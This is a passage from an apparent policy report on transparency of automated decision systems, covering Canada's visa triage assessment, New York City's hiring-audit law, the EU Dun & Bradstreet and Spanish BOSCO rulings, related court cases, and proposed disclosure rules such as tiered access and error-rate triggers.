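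Canada's impact assessments cover particular systems and are much longer. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment for an algorithm that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which cover visits such as holidays. The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the department must adopt. This system's score put it at level 2 of 4, meaning moderate impact.

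According to the assessment, the algorithm sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible without an officer's help, but only officers refuse applications. The department doesn't show them the algorithm's rules or its analysis of the case. A published review by Canada's National Research Council describes the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, which the department retrains every three months. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

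Yet the documents give little detail about which facts the tree uses or how it decides that an application is complex. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The department also ticked boxes to confirm that it had documented matters such as its tests for bias, but repeatedly noted that this documentation wasn't public. The lack of detail is strange because a decision tree is one of the few machine-learning models that an organisation could print as a flow chart.

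### What visa applicants wanted to know

Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Three of these were specifically about temporary resident visas and made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

One person posted about a friend who had a layover of about four hours in Canada and had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. An officer refused the visa, citing insufficient finances for the trip as one reason, but did not explain what would have been sufficient. The paper takes its title from the poster's question, "Is this not enough?"

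Other users tried to work out the answer from their own cases. They advised applicants to show that they owned property, include a letter from an employer approving their leave, and avoid any hint that they might want to stay. Users also compared waiting times. One had expected to wait up to 400 days, based on the official figure, while another had just received a decision after 270. This resembles the mathematical model of a secret lending rule, in which applicants guess the rule from their friends' results. Das and colleagues worry that such guessing could encourage people to misrepresent themselves, which would give officers more to check and delay decisions for everyone.

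The researchers conclude that the official documents make the system understandable to auditors, but not to applicants. That seems to describe the documents accurately. The Reddit posts are weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't ask whether any of the posters had seen the assessment, and people with a straightforward approval have little reason to post. The researchers didn't interview lawyers either, so the study can't show whether the assessment helps someone prepare a client's case.

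Using the study to criticise the assessment has a more basic problem. The applicants mostly wanted to know why an officer had refused them, and the algorithm doesn't refuse anyone. A better refusal letter would help them more than the whole decision tree, which doesn't show how much money the officer expected a traveller to have for a four-hour layover.

Immigration lawyers had complained about the letters, but in connection with a different tool, Chinook, which condenses visa files so that officers can get through them faster. Critics blamed it for refusals too generic to be about a particular applicant. The department says Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not an AI system, and that it makes no decisions. The sorting algorithm is the best-documented part of the process, but its assessment doesn't cover Chinook or the letters, which caused most of the trouble.

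### New York City's law on hiring tools

Governments have also imposed disclosure duties on private companies. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates of the tool's use.

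The audit measures each group's *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing it.

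For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had not found.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
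|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures can't show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have emailed their notices, which the law allows, and the students didn't submit applications that might have prompted an email. The law was also only a few months old, so some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

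The biggest problem is the law's definition. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies rent the same software. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and the CV and interview 30% each. The other gives the interview 40%, and the score and CV 30% each. If neither lets the score overrule anything, the law covers only the first. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a company that posts nothing is exempt or ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 replied that the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer saying it believed it wasn't required to.

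The city could remove much of this doubt by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a short statement explaining why it was exempt. A missing document would then show that the employer had not complied. The city could also have collected the audits in one place instead of leaving each employer to post its own.

The audits that employers did publish are suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8 for some group. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer's lawyer might well advise against posting, because a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

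One employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It didn't reply to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool. But if employers tend to publish only flattering audits, nobody can use the published ones to judge hiring software in general. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. About a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

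The law changed at least one employer's behaviour. A company told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

### How the city enforced the hiring law

The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints. When the comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached that department.

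The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department hadn't consulted the city's technology office or followed its formal procedure for these reviews. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

This is evidence that publishing documents is not enough to ensure compliance. The documents were online, but the officials responsible for checking them missed most of the faults that other officials found. If 32 more audits had been posted and the same officials had reviewed them, the city would presumably have missed many more faults.

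Complaints from the public didn't make up for this. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor, counts two in two years. That isn't the best source, but a low number is unsurprising. To complain, a rejected applicant has to suspect that software scored them, know that the law exists, and guess that the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to apply. Applicants can't sue under the law over a missing audit, so complaining to the city is about all they can do.

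### Who uses the disclosures

Few job applicants are probably reading the New York audits. Even after an hour of training, the students often failed to find anything in 30 minutes. On average, they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers had put the documents in a website's footer, and others on an FAQ page or among their diversity reports. When students thought they had found an audit, they were right only 31% of the time. At half an hour per employer, someone applying for 50 jobs would spend 25 hours searching.

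It is also unclear what the applicant would do next. The audits were mostly tables with little explanation. An applicant can ask for another form of assessment, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. The applicant's only other option is not to apply.

There is less evidence about who reads government registers. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated whether its records improve public understanding and trust. Its progress page gives no results and describes the work as an analysis of the published records. Finding out what people understand would also require testing readers.

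The visible users of registers are mostly intermediaries. Tesseract Academy combined the separate UK records into a single dataset, because patterns are hard to see one record at a time. In Australia, an outside site, APS AI Tracker, had to build the version history for one department's AI statement. Its *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* page logs every change to the statement and had recorded seven revisions by August 2026, the last of which added more than 5,000 characters. The site also marks wording that several agencies share, which could help a journalist tell a considered statement from a copied one.

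Officials may get much of the benefit of a register before it is published. A department has to find out what algorithms it uses before it can register them. The UK government asked each department to search its whole organisation for them, while New York City hasn't managed to identify its own after three years of prompting from the comptroller. A register also lets a council see what others have bought before it signs a contract. Estonia translated the UK standard and tried it out, which suggests that officials there thought it was worth having. However, most of these claims come from people who run or promote the registers, and nobody seems to have measured how often a record changed an official's mind.

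Registers are more clearly useful to journalists. A register can show a newsroom like Lighthouse Reports which systems exist, so it can make much more precise requests for models and data. Reporters can also use a register to embarrass a government that isn't filling it in. Because anyone could count the UK's records, the press could report that the government had published only 33. About a year later there were nearly four times as many, but the government had already planned to add more, so the bad publicity can't explain the whole increase.

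## What courts have ordered organisations to disclose

Public bodies write their own register entries, which can satisfy the rules while leaving out most of the method. Someone who wants more information can sue. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled on what a credit-scoring company must tell a woman about her score. That September, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of a program that checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity.

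### A good score and a refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman known as CK who was refused a phone contract in Austria costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. When CK asked how the assessment was made, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting", but the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

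Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what she would need. The left-hand column of the table lists what the expert identified.

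| What the company should provide | What CK could do with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data it used, such as her date of birth, address and sex | Check that the facts are right |
| The mathematical formula | Redo the calculation |
| The value it gave her for each factor | Put her own numbers into the formula |
| The intervals within which different facts get the same value | Check that it put her in the right age band, for example |
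| Scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that it really used this rule |

The last item may look excessive, but CK's mismatched score shows why the expert wanted it. Suppose the company said that it averages three factors, and that CK got 80 for age, 75 for address and 85 for sex. The average is 80, so the sum works. But anyone can make up a formula that gives 80 for one person. It is much harder to make one up that also gives the right scores for 500 other people. (Testing it on them would mean using their data, which the law protects too.)

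The information on the list would be enough to replicate the decision, but only CK would receive it. The Austrian judges thought she needed all of it to check what the company had told her, and asked the Court of Justice whether European law entitled her to it.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least have a human intervene if the person asks, and let the person give their side and contest the decision.

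Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an explanation of what the processing means for them.

Lawyers had disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual result. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that it didn't, partly because such an explanation is mentioned only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. The Court of Justice settled the matter in CK's case, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result it gave.

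The court also ruled that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if facts about her had been different. If the company's real assessment of her differed from the one she saw, it must also explain the difference.

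This fits the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, in which seeing the exact rule made people worse at spotting bad refusals. But the court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which CK would have to take on trust, and she had already received one explanation that didn't match what happened.

The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's list, and it left most of the checking to authorities and courts rather than to CK. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests on both sides case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

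This is tiered disclosure by court order. It prevents a company from settling the matter simply by claiming a trade secret. But it depends heavily on the officials who weigh that claim, and in CK's case officials had already accepted the company's word.

The word "solely" in Article 22 could have left CK with no rights. The phone operator didn't know the formula, and Dun & Bradstreet hadn't refused her anything, so each could have said the other was responsible. The Court of Justice had closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit score. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender or shop "draws strongly" on it. A company that gives the score little weight among many other factors may still fall outside the rule, and applicants will rarely know how much weight a company gives it.

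In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

### How a home-made calculator exposed BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households and some other groups a discount on their electricity bills. People apply to their electricity company, which uses government software called BOSCO to check whether they qualify. The conditions are public because the law sets them out.

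Civio, a Spanish organisation that does investigative journalism and campaigns for open government, had turned those conditions into an online calculator so people could check whether they were eligible. Some people then reported being refused although the calculator showed that they qualified. In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and source code. The ministry didn't reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council told the ministry to release the technical specification and the test results but allowed it to withhold the code.

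The papers were enough for Civio to find faults. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* dates the discovery to 2019 and describes "significant errors that prevented eligible individuals from receiving aid".

The method is worth copying. When the rules are public, anyone can write a second program that follows them and investigate each case where the two programs disagree, though the error may be in the second program. This requires no access to the government's software, but it depends on people reporting what happened to them, so it can miss faults that affect few people. If a fault affects only large families with one disabled parent and income from abroad, for example, perhaps none of them will ever try the calculator. Someone reading the code could find that fault without waiting for it to harm anyone.

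Civio lost in court in December 2021 and again in April 2024, when the appeal court also ordered it to pay legal costs. It won in September 2025.

### Security and intellectual property

The Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), explains why the lower courts had refused disclosure. They relied heavily on a report by an official in the ministry that ran BOSCO's computers. The official warned that if the code were public, an attacker could study it for an unknown flaw, and the ministry's staff might not notice the attack. The attacker could then read or alter records of people's incomes and disabilities, and of whether they were victims of domestic violence. The official also mentioned phishing and the use of the ministry's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

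The government's other main ground for refusing disclosure was intellectual property. Spain's transparency law lets an agency limit access when disclosure would damage intellectual property. FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software, calls the ministry's claim vague.

The appeal court also reasoned that BOSCO is only a tool. In its view, what matters legally is whether a refusal complies with the law, and a household can challenge a refusal in court whatever software produced it. This argument is weak because the refusals came without reasons. Civio reports that the Supreme Court took account of the missing reasons, and of the fact that BOSCO decides automatically instead of advising an official. The court also pointed to the "multiplier effect" of an error in the program, which wrongs every household in the same position.

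Civio won the case, and this is its account, but it quotes the judgment at length. On intellectual property, the court found that the government had shown only a "mere risk of potential harm" and hadn't explained how releasing the code would hurt it. Protection is also weaker when the state owns the program and isn't trying to sell it. On security, the court accepted that publishing code can be risky, but held that the lower courts had believed the experts' warnings without weighing anything against them. If the mere possibility of an attack were enough to justify secrecy, no government would have to release code.

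The court added that outsiders might make the program safer by finding security holes, though it called both this benefit and the security risk hypothetical. That seems right, because nobody had shown that BOSCO's code contained a dangerous flaw or that volunteers would read it. The stronger point is that a ministry can plan for disclosure by building a system that doesn't depend on secrecy. The personal records were never at issue, because Civio had asked only for the program.

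At the hearing, Civio had offered to settle for the part of the code that makes the decision if it couldn't have everything, so that it could check that part against the law. Disclosing only that part would have met many of the security objections, and another government might find it an easier place to start.

It is uncertain how widely the ruling will apply. Civio expects it to cover any algorithm that public bodies use in decisions affecting citizens. But the court's reasoning on intellectual property relied partly on the state's ownership of BOSCO, so a council that rents its software from a company would have a better argument for refusing disclosure.

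### Waiting for the code

The government lost in September 2025 and didn't hand over the code that year. In its management report for 2025, Civio listed enforcing the ruling among its aims for 2026. Its public file of documents from the lawsuit ends with the judgment and records no delivery of the code. As of August 2026, Civio was preparing new requests for other algorithms, in social security and public employment services, that would cite the judgment, according to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026). The post was written for the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports such lawsuits.

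The legal result of the most far-reaching disclosure order in this field is clear, but it has no known practical result, and researchers can't yet study what the code revealed.

### Why a person and the public need different things

The two courts were answering different questions, so their judgments don't contradict each other. One held that a formula isn't an adequate explanation, and seven months later the other ordered a government to release an entire program.

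CK needed to understand one decision about herself, and perhaps to challenge it, and thousands of lines of code would not have helped her do that. The Court of Justice was therefore protecting something close to due process and self-advocacy. Civio wanted to know whether a program followed the law for everyone, which it could not have learned from a letter to one refused pensioner, however clear and honest. The Spanish court therefore relied on the democratic and error-finding arguments.

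The two legal rights differ in who can use them and against whom. CK's right comes from data protection law, so it binds companies as well as governments, but only the person whose data the organisation processed can use it. Civio's comes from freedom of information law, which anyone can use, but only against public bodies. Neither right would let a journalist demand Dun & Bradstreet's formula, even if it were unfair to everyone under 30. Each of those people could ask only about their own score.

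### Three earlier cases that left the formula secret

Courts have often dealt with secret algorithms without ordering anyone to disclose them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of ProPublica's audit. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't contest the score's accuracy because Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, kept the weights secret.

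The court rejected Loomis's challenge. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to carry warnings, including that the company won't reveal how it weighs the factors and that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias.

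Checking the inputs is valuable, as the clerk's mistake in the PSA example shows. But without the weights a defendant may be unable to show that a mistake mattered, which was Mr Rodríguez's problem in New York. The Wisconsin judges had trouble with the secrecy themselves. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. (The court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.)

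Houston's school district rated teachers using scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. Their expert couldn't reproduce the scores, despite having seen far more of the software than any teacher could. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's could change everyone else's. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores.

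The judge didn't think SAS should have to disclose its secret algorithm, though. If a public body uses a secret algorithm in a way that denies people due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the algorithm secret. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing to flag people for fraud investigations. The state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour if they knew how it worked. It told the court that the model was simple, but in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague said it couldn't check this. The law behind SyRI also didn't require the state to tell people that it had flagged them. The court found that the law breached the right to private life because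 it was too opaque and had too few safeguards, and the government didn't appeal.

Neither decision led an organisation to explain its system or disclose any code. That may not matter much to the people affected, since a Houston teacher who keeps her job has less need to know how SAS would have scored her. But the public learned nothing about the accuracy of the scores or the flags, and another school district could go on using the same software.

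### The case against trade secrecy, and the companies' answer

In the best-known criticism of these claims, *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from defendants in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a company's work, and criminal defendants aren't competitors. When companies sue each other, courts routinely make them exchange secrets under a protective order, with penalties for anyone who passes the information on, and Wexler sees no good reason to trust defence lawyers less than business rivals.

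Companies also have a real interest in keeping their algorithms secret. Northpointe has described its algorithms as the core of its business. A scoring formula is hard to patent, and copyright protects the code but not the idea behind it, so secrecy may be the only protection a vendor has. Letting one expert read the code under a protective order carries little risk. If 2,000 defendants a year each had the right to send an expert, a leak would become much more likely, and the company would have to pay lawyers for each review.

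That argument supports limiting how disclosure happens, but only weakly supports refusing it altogether. A court-appointed expert could examine the formula once and report to everyone. An agency could also make disclosure a condition of the contract, so vendors know the terms before they bid.

Protective orders keep an expert's findings secret as well as the code, a drawback that Wexler's opponents rarely mention. New York City's crime laboratory used its own software to match suspects to mixed DNA samples. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert see the code under a protective order, and he found that the program sometimes dropped data from the calculation without telling the user. The laboratory defended its results. The expert couldn't tell other defendants what he had seen until the following year, when ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order.

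The European arrangement for CK could have the same drawback. If an authority examines a formula in private and finds a fault, other people with the same kind of score may never hear of it unless the authority publishes it.

### What the Uber fine turned on

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the low ratings persisted, the block could become permanent. Blocked drivers lost their income from the platform. The case arose from complaints by 171 drivers in France.

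The fine against Uber was mainly for breaching Article 22, rather than for secrecy. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, cites "the complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. PPC Land notes that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two findings.

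Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation.

This decision gives companies a reason to put a person in the process. That could help drivers if the person properly examines the evidence. If the person approves whatever the software recommends, drivers could be worse off, because the company would claim that the decision was no longer solely automated and that it owed them no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The Dutch authority anticipated this problem in draft guidance from 2025, which argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when they should.

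In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions to several drivers it had removed from its platform. That October, a lower court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying.

### How much a few cases can show

| Case | Began | Decision | What the organisation had to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | 2013 | 2016 | Nothing; reports must carry warnings |
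| Houston teachers | 2014 | 2017 | Nothing; the district later settled |
| SyRI | 2018 | 2020 | Nothing; the law behind it fell |
| BOSCO | 2018 | 2025 | The source code |
| Dun & Bradstreet | By 2019 | 2025 | An explanation to one person |
| Uber fine | 2020 | 2026 | Nothing; a fine, under appeal |

The quickest of these cases took about two years and the slowest took seven. Many algorithms are in use for less than seven years, and Rotterdam ran its fraud model for only about four. A court may therefore order an agency to release a program it has already replaced, and people who lost money because of the program may no longer have the documents they need to claim it back.

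These disputes are not typical either. Few people would spend more than five years in court over a €10 phone contract, and we can infer little from CK's case about how often credit scores are wrong. Civio chose BOSCO when it already had evidence of errors and a lawyer willing to take the case to the highest court. An organisation that expects to lose can settle, as Houston did, and avoid a final ruling that would help others. If an agency corrects a mistake after a lawyer's letter, the case doesn't appear in the law reports.

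Decisions are also a poor guide to what organisations end up doing. Uber is contesting two earlier Dutch fines too. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were being challenged.

Courts mostly decide what the law requires and seldom test whether disclosure works. The judges in CK's case held that an explanation must be intelligible, but they didn't ask whether people like her understand the kind they suggested. The Spanish judges didn't need to find more errors in BOSCO's code. The calculator and the specification had already exposed some errors six years before the ruling, and only reading the code could show how many others there were.

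## Proposals for disclosure rules, tested against the evidence

A legislator has to set disclosure rules for thousands of organisations, many of which haven't built their algorithms yet, whereas the judges in the Dun & Bradstreet and BOSCO cases each decided what one organisation had to reveal, after years of argument. The main proposals differ over what organisations should disclose and to whom, and the audits and experiments suggest how well each would work.

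### Publishing everything

The simplest rule would make public bodies publish every algorithm they use to make decisions about people, including the code. Information commissioners and courts would enforce it. Citron's proposal that vendors release their source code was an early version. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) wants the code of all publicly funded software to be public.

French law lets people request source code that public bodies write. Since 2017, an agency that bases a decision on an algorithm has also had to tell the person, if they ask, which settings and weights it applied to their case. But the law exempts protected secrets, and the family-benefits agency still withheld its current risk score from La Quadrature du Net.

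The evidence supports part of this design. Someone reading the source code of Colorado's benefits system in 2005 might well have noticed an income limit that appeared in no law. But source code revealed little in the audits, which relied much more on trained models and outcomes. A rule that covered everything would require publishing claimants' records, which no government should do.

Another concern is that people will game a disclosed algorithm. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) argues that people can adapt to a published algorithm faster than an institution can adjust it, as with the industry that helps people raise their credit scores without becoming safer borrowers. This is a strong objection to publishing a tax agency's audit triggers, but a weak one to disclosing a program like BOSCO, because it applies conditions that are already in the law.

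### Giving each affected person the reasons

A second design requires the organisation using the algorithm to explain each unfavourable decision to the person affected, and a regulator enforces this duty. US lenders already do this. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines for such explanations. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says they should be "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms".

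The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment is the best evidence for this design, and it suggests that the letter should give the facts on file, not the exact rule. The main weakness is that the person has to take the explanation on trust, and one letter can't show how the model treats everyone else.

One variant would let refused applicants change the facts they entered and see whether the result changes, without seeing how the system works inside. In the experiment on university admissions, people learned more from doing this than from a chart of the weights. An applicant who changes only her age and gets the loan would also have evidence to show a regulator. An organisation worried about gaming would probably limit the number of tries.

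### Tiered disclosure

Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* proposes "qualified transparency", which means deciding how much to reveal, to whom and how soon. People affected by a decision might get the reasons for it, the public might get a summary, and auditors might get full access if they keep what they see confidential.

Cofone and Strandburg write that the confidential material could go to independent auditors, an expert agency, a judge, or trusted bodies such as unions. An organisation can also release code with the sensitive lines removed, or let approved researchers run a limited set of tests.

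In Amsterdam, the public got the test results while the records stayed private, which shows that this arrangement can work. The two-tier notices that BritainThinks' participants designed suggest that people would accept it, provided they can get the details if they need them.

The weak point of a tiered rule is that people in the confidential tier may miss faults, as New York City's officials did with the hiring audits, or have to keep quiet about them, as the expert on the city's DNA software did. Cofone and Strandburg accept that intermediaries have their own interests, and say that regulators should pay attention to who funds an auditor. A good tiered rule would also require auditors to publish their findings, even when they can't publish the code.

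### Allowing only models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that organisations should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, rather than trying to explain those models afterwards. This would prevent much of the problem from arising. A simplified explanation can't match the model in every case, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten.

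Rudin suggested two rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. The milder one would make any organisation that uses an opaque model report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Under either rule, a regulator would need to check the comparison.

Her best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS that fits in one sentence. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, this was about as accurate as COMPAS. (It also treats men and women differently, which a defendant could see at once and object to.)

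People disagree about how often this is possible. Rudin argues that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Cofone and Strandburg agree that the loss of accuracy is often small, but say it varies. For tables of facts about people, such as criminal records, Rudin is probably right in most cases. But nobody has a one-sentence rule for reading mammograms, and the citizens' juries put accuracy first in medical decisions. The milder rule suits these differences better because it requires the organisation to show how much accuracy a simpler model would lose.

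Rudin's proposal makes faults easier for outsiders to find, but a readable model can still be inaccurate or unfair. Amsterdam's model was easy to inspect and still treated groups unequally, and the PSA's violence flag is simple but usually wrong. Short rules can also be easier to game.

### Using error rates as a trigger

Cofone and Strandburg start from the fact that organisations making decisions on the public's behalf also have their own interests. They give the example of PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen and was wrong at least 99.4% of the time. A police department will complain to the vendor about a crime the software missed, but the people it wrongly flags have no say, so nobody with influence has much reason to fix those errors.

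Their test uses patterns of error to decide when an organisation should have to reveal more:

1. The organisation publishes its *error profile*: how often it wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly approves them, in total and for each group. It also publishes how it measured the errors, how representative its data are, and how outcomes differ between groups.
2. A regulator or court looks for warning signs. The algorithm may make many errors of both kinds. The errors may be lopsided, with far more of one kind than the other for no good social reason. Or they may be unequal, so that one group suffers more errors, or a worse kind.
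3. If there is a warning sign, the regulator presumes that the organisation has put its own interests first. The organisation has to justify the pattern.
4. If it can't, it must disclose more, in stages. It might start with the algorithm's aim and data sources, then move on to the factors and weights.
5. An organisation that pleads gaming or trade secrecy has to prove its case. It must show, for example, that people would use the information to cheat and not mainly to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Even then, it may have to show the details to an auditor.

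Some lopsided errors are justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go to avoid convicting one innocent person. Refusing food aid to a hungry family is almost certainly worse than giving it to a family that doesn't qualify, so an agency whose errors are mostly wrongful refusals would need to justify that imbalance.

The table shows three invented lenders. Each has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, 600 applicants would repay a loan and 400 would not.

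| Lender and group | Wrongful refusals (of 600) | Wrongful approvals (of 400) | All errors (of 1,000) | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern, A | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 100 (10%) | No |
| Northern, B | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 100 (10%) | No |
| Central, A | 30 (5%) | 70 (17.5%) | 100 (10%) | Yes |
| Central, B | 90 (15%) | 10 (2.5%) | 100 (10%) | Yes |
| Southern, A | 30 (5%) | 20 (5%) | 50 (5%) | Yes |
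| Southern, B | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 200 (20%) | Yes |

If the lenders published only totals for all their applicants, Northern and Central would look identical, with 10% wrongful refusals and 10% wrongful approvals. But at Central, a creditworthy person from group B is three times as likely to be refused as one from group A, and group A gets most of the wrongful approvals. Cofone and Strandburg see the same pattern in COMPAS, whose overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants.

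Group B's undeserved loans don't make up for its undeserved refusals, even though Southern's errors are balanced within each group. People who can't repay end up worse off, and their defaults become data that can lower the scores of others like them.

Central might argue that publishing its factors would invite gaming. But group B has 90 wrongful refusals, so many honest applicants could use the information to correct a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg admit that the low number of wrongful approvals makes the worry more believable, since Central has evidently tried to avoid them. However, the number is low only in group B. Central tolerates 70 wrongful approvals in group A, which makes it hard to believe that undeserved loans are its main concern.

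Under the test, an organisation has little to answer for if its algorithm makes few errors for any group, and a company that sells such an algorithm has its best claim to trade secrecy. There is little worth protecting in an algorithm that makes many errors of both kinds, and the hard cases fall between these two extremes.

### Where the trigger could go wrong

Cofone and Strandburg set no numerical thresholds because they think the right level depends on the decision. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, which is especially difficult for small groups. If only 30 creditworthy people from a group apply, three extra refusals raise the refusal rate from 10% to 20%, which could easily happen by chance.

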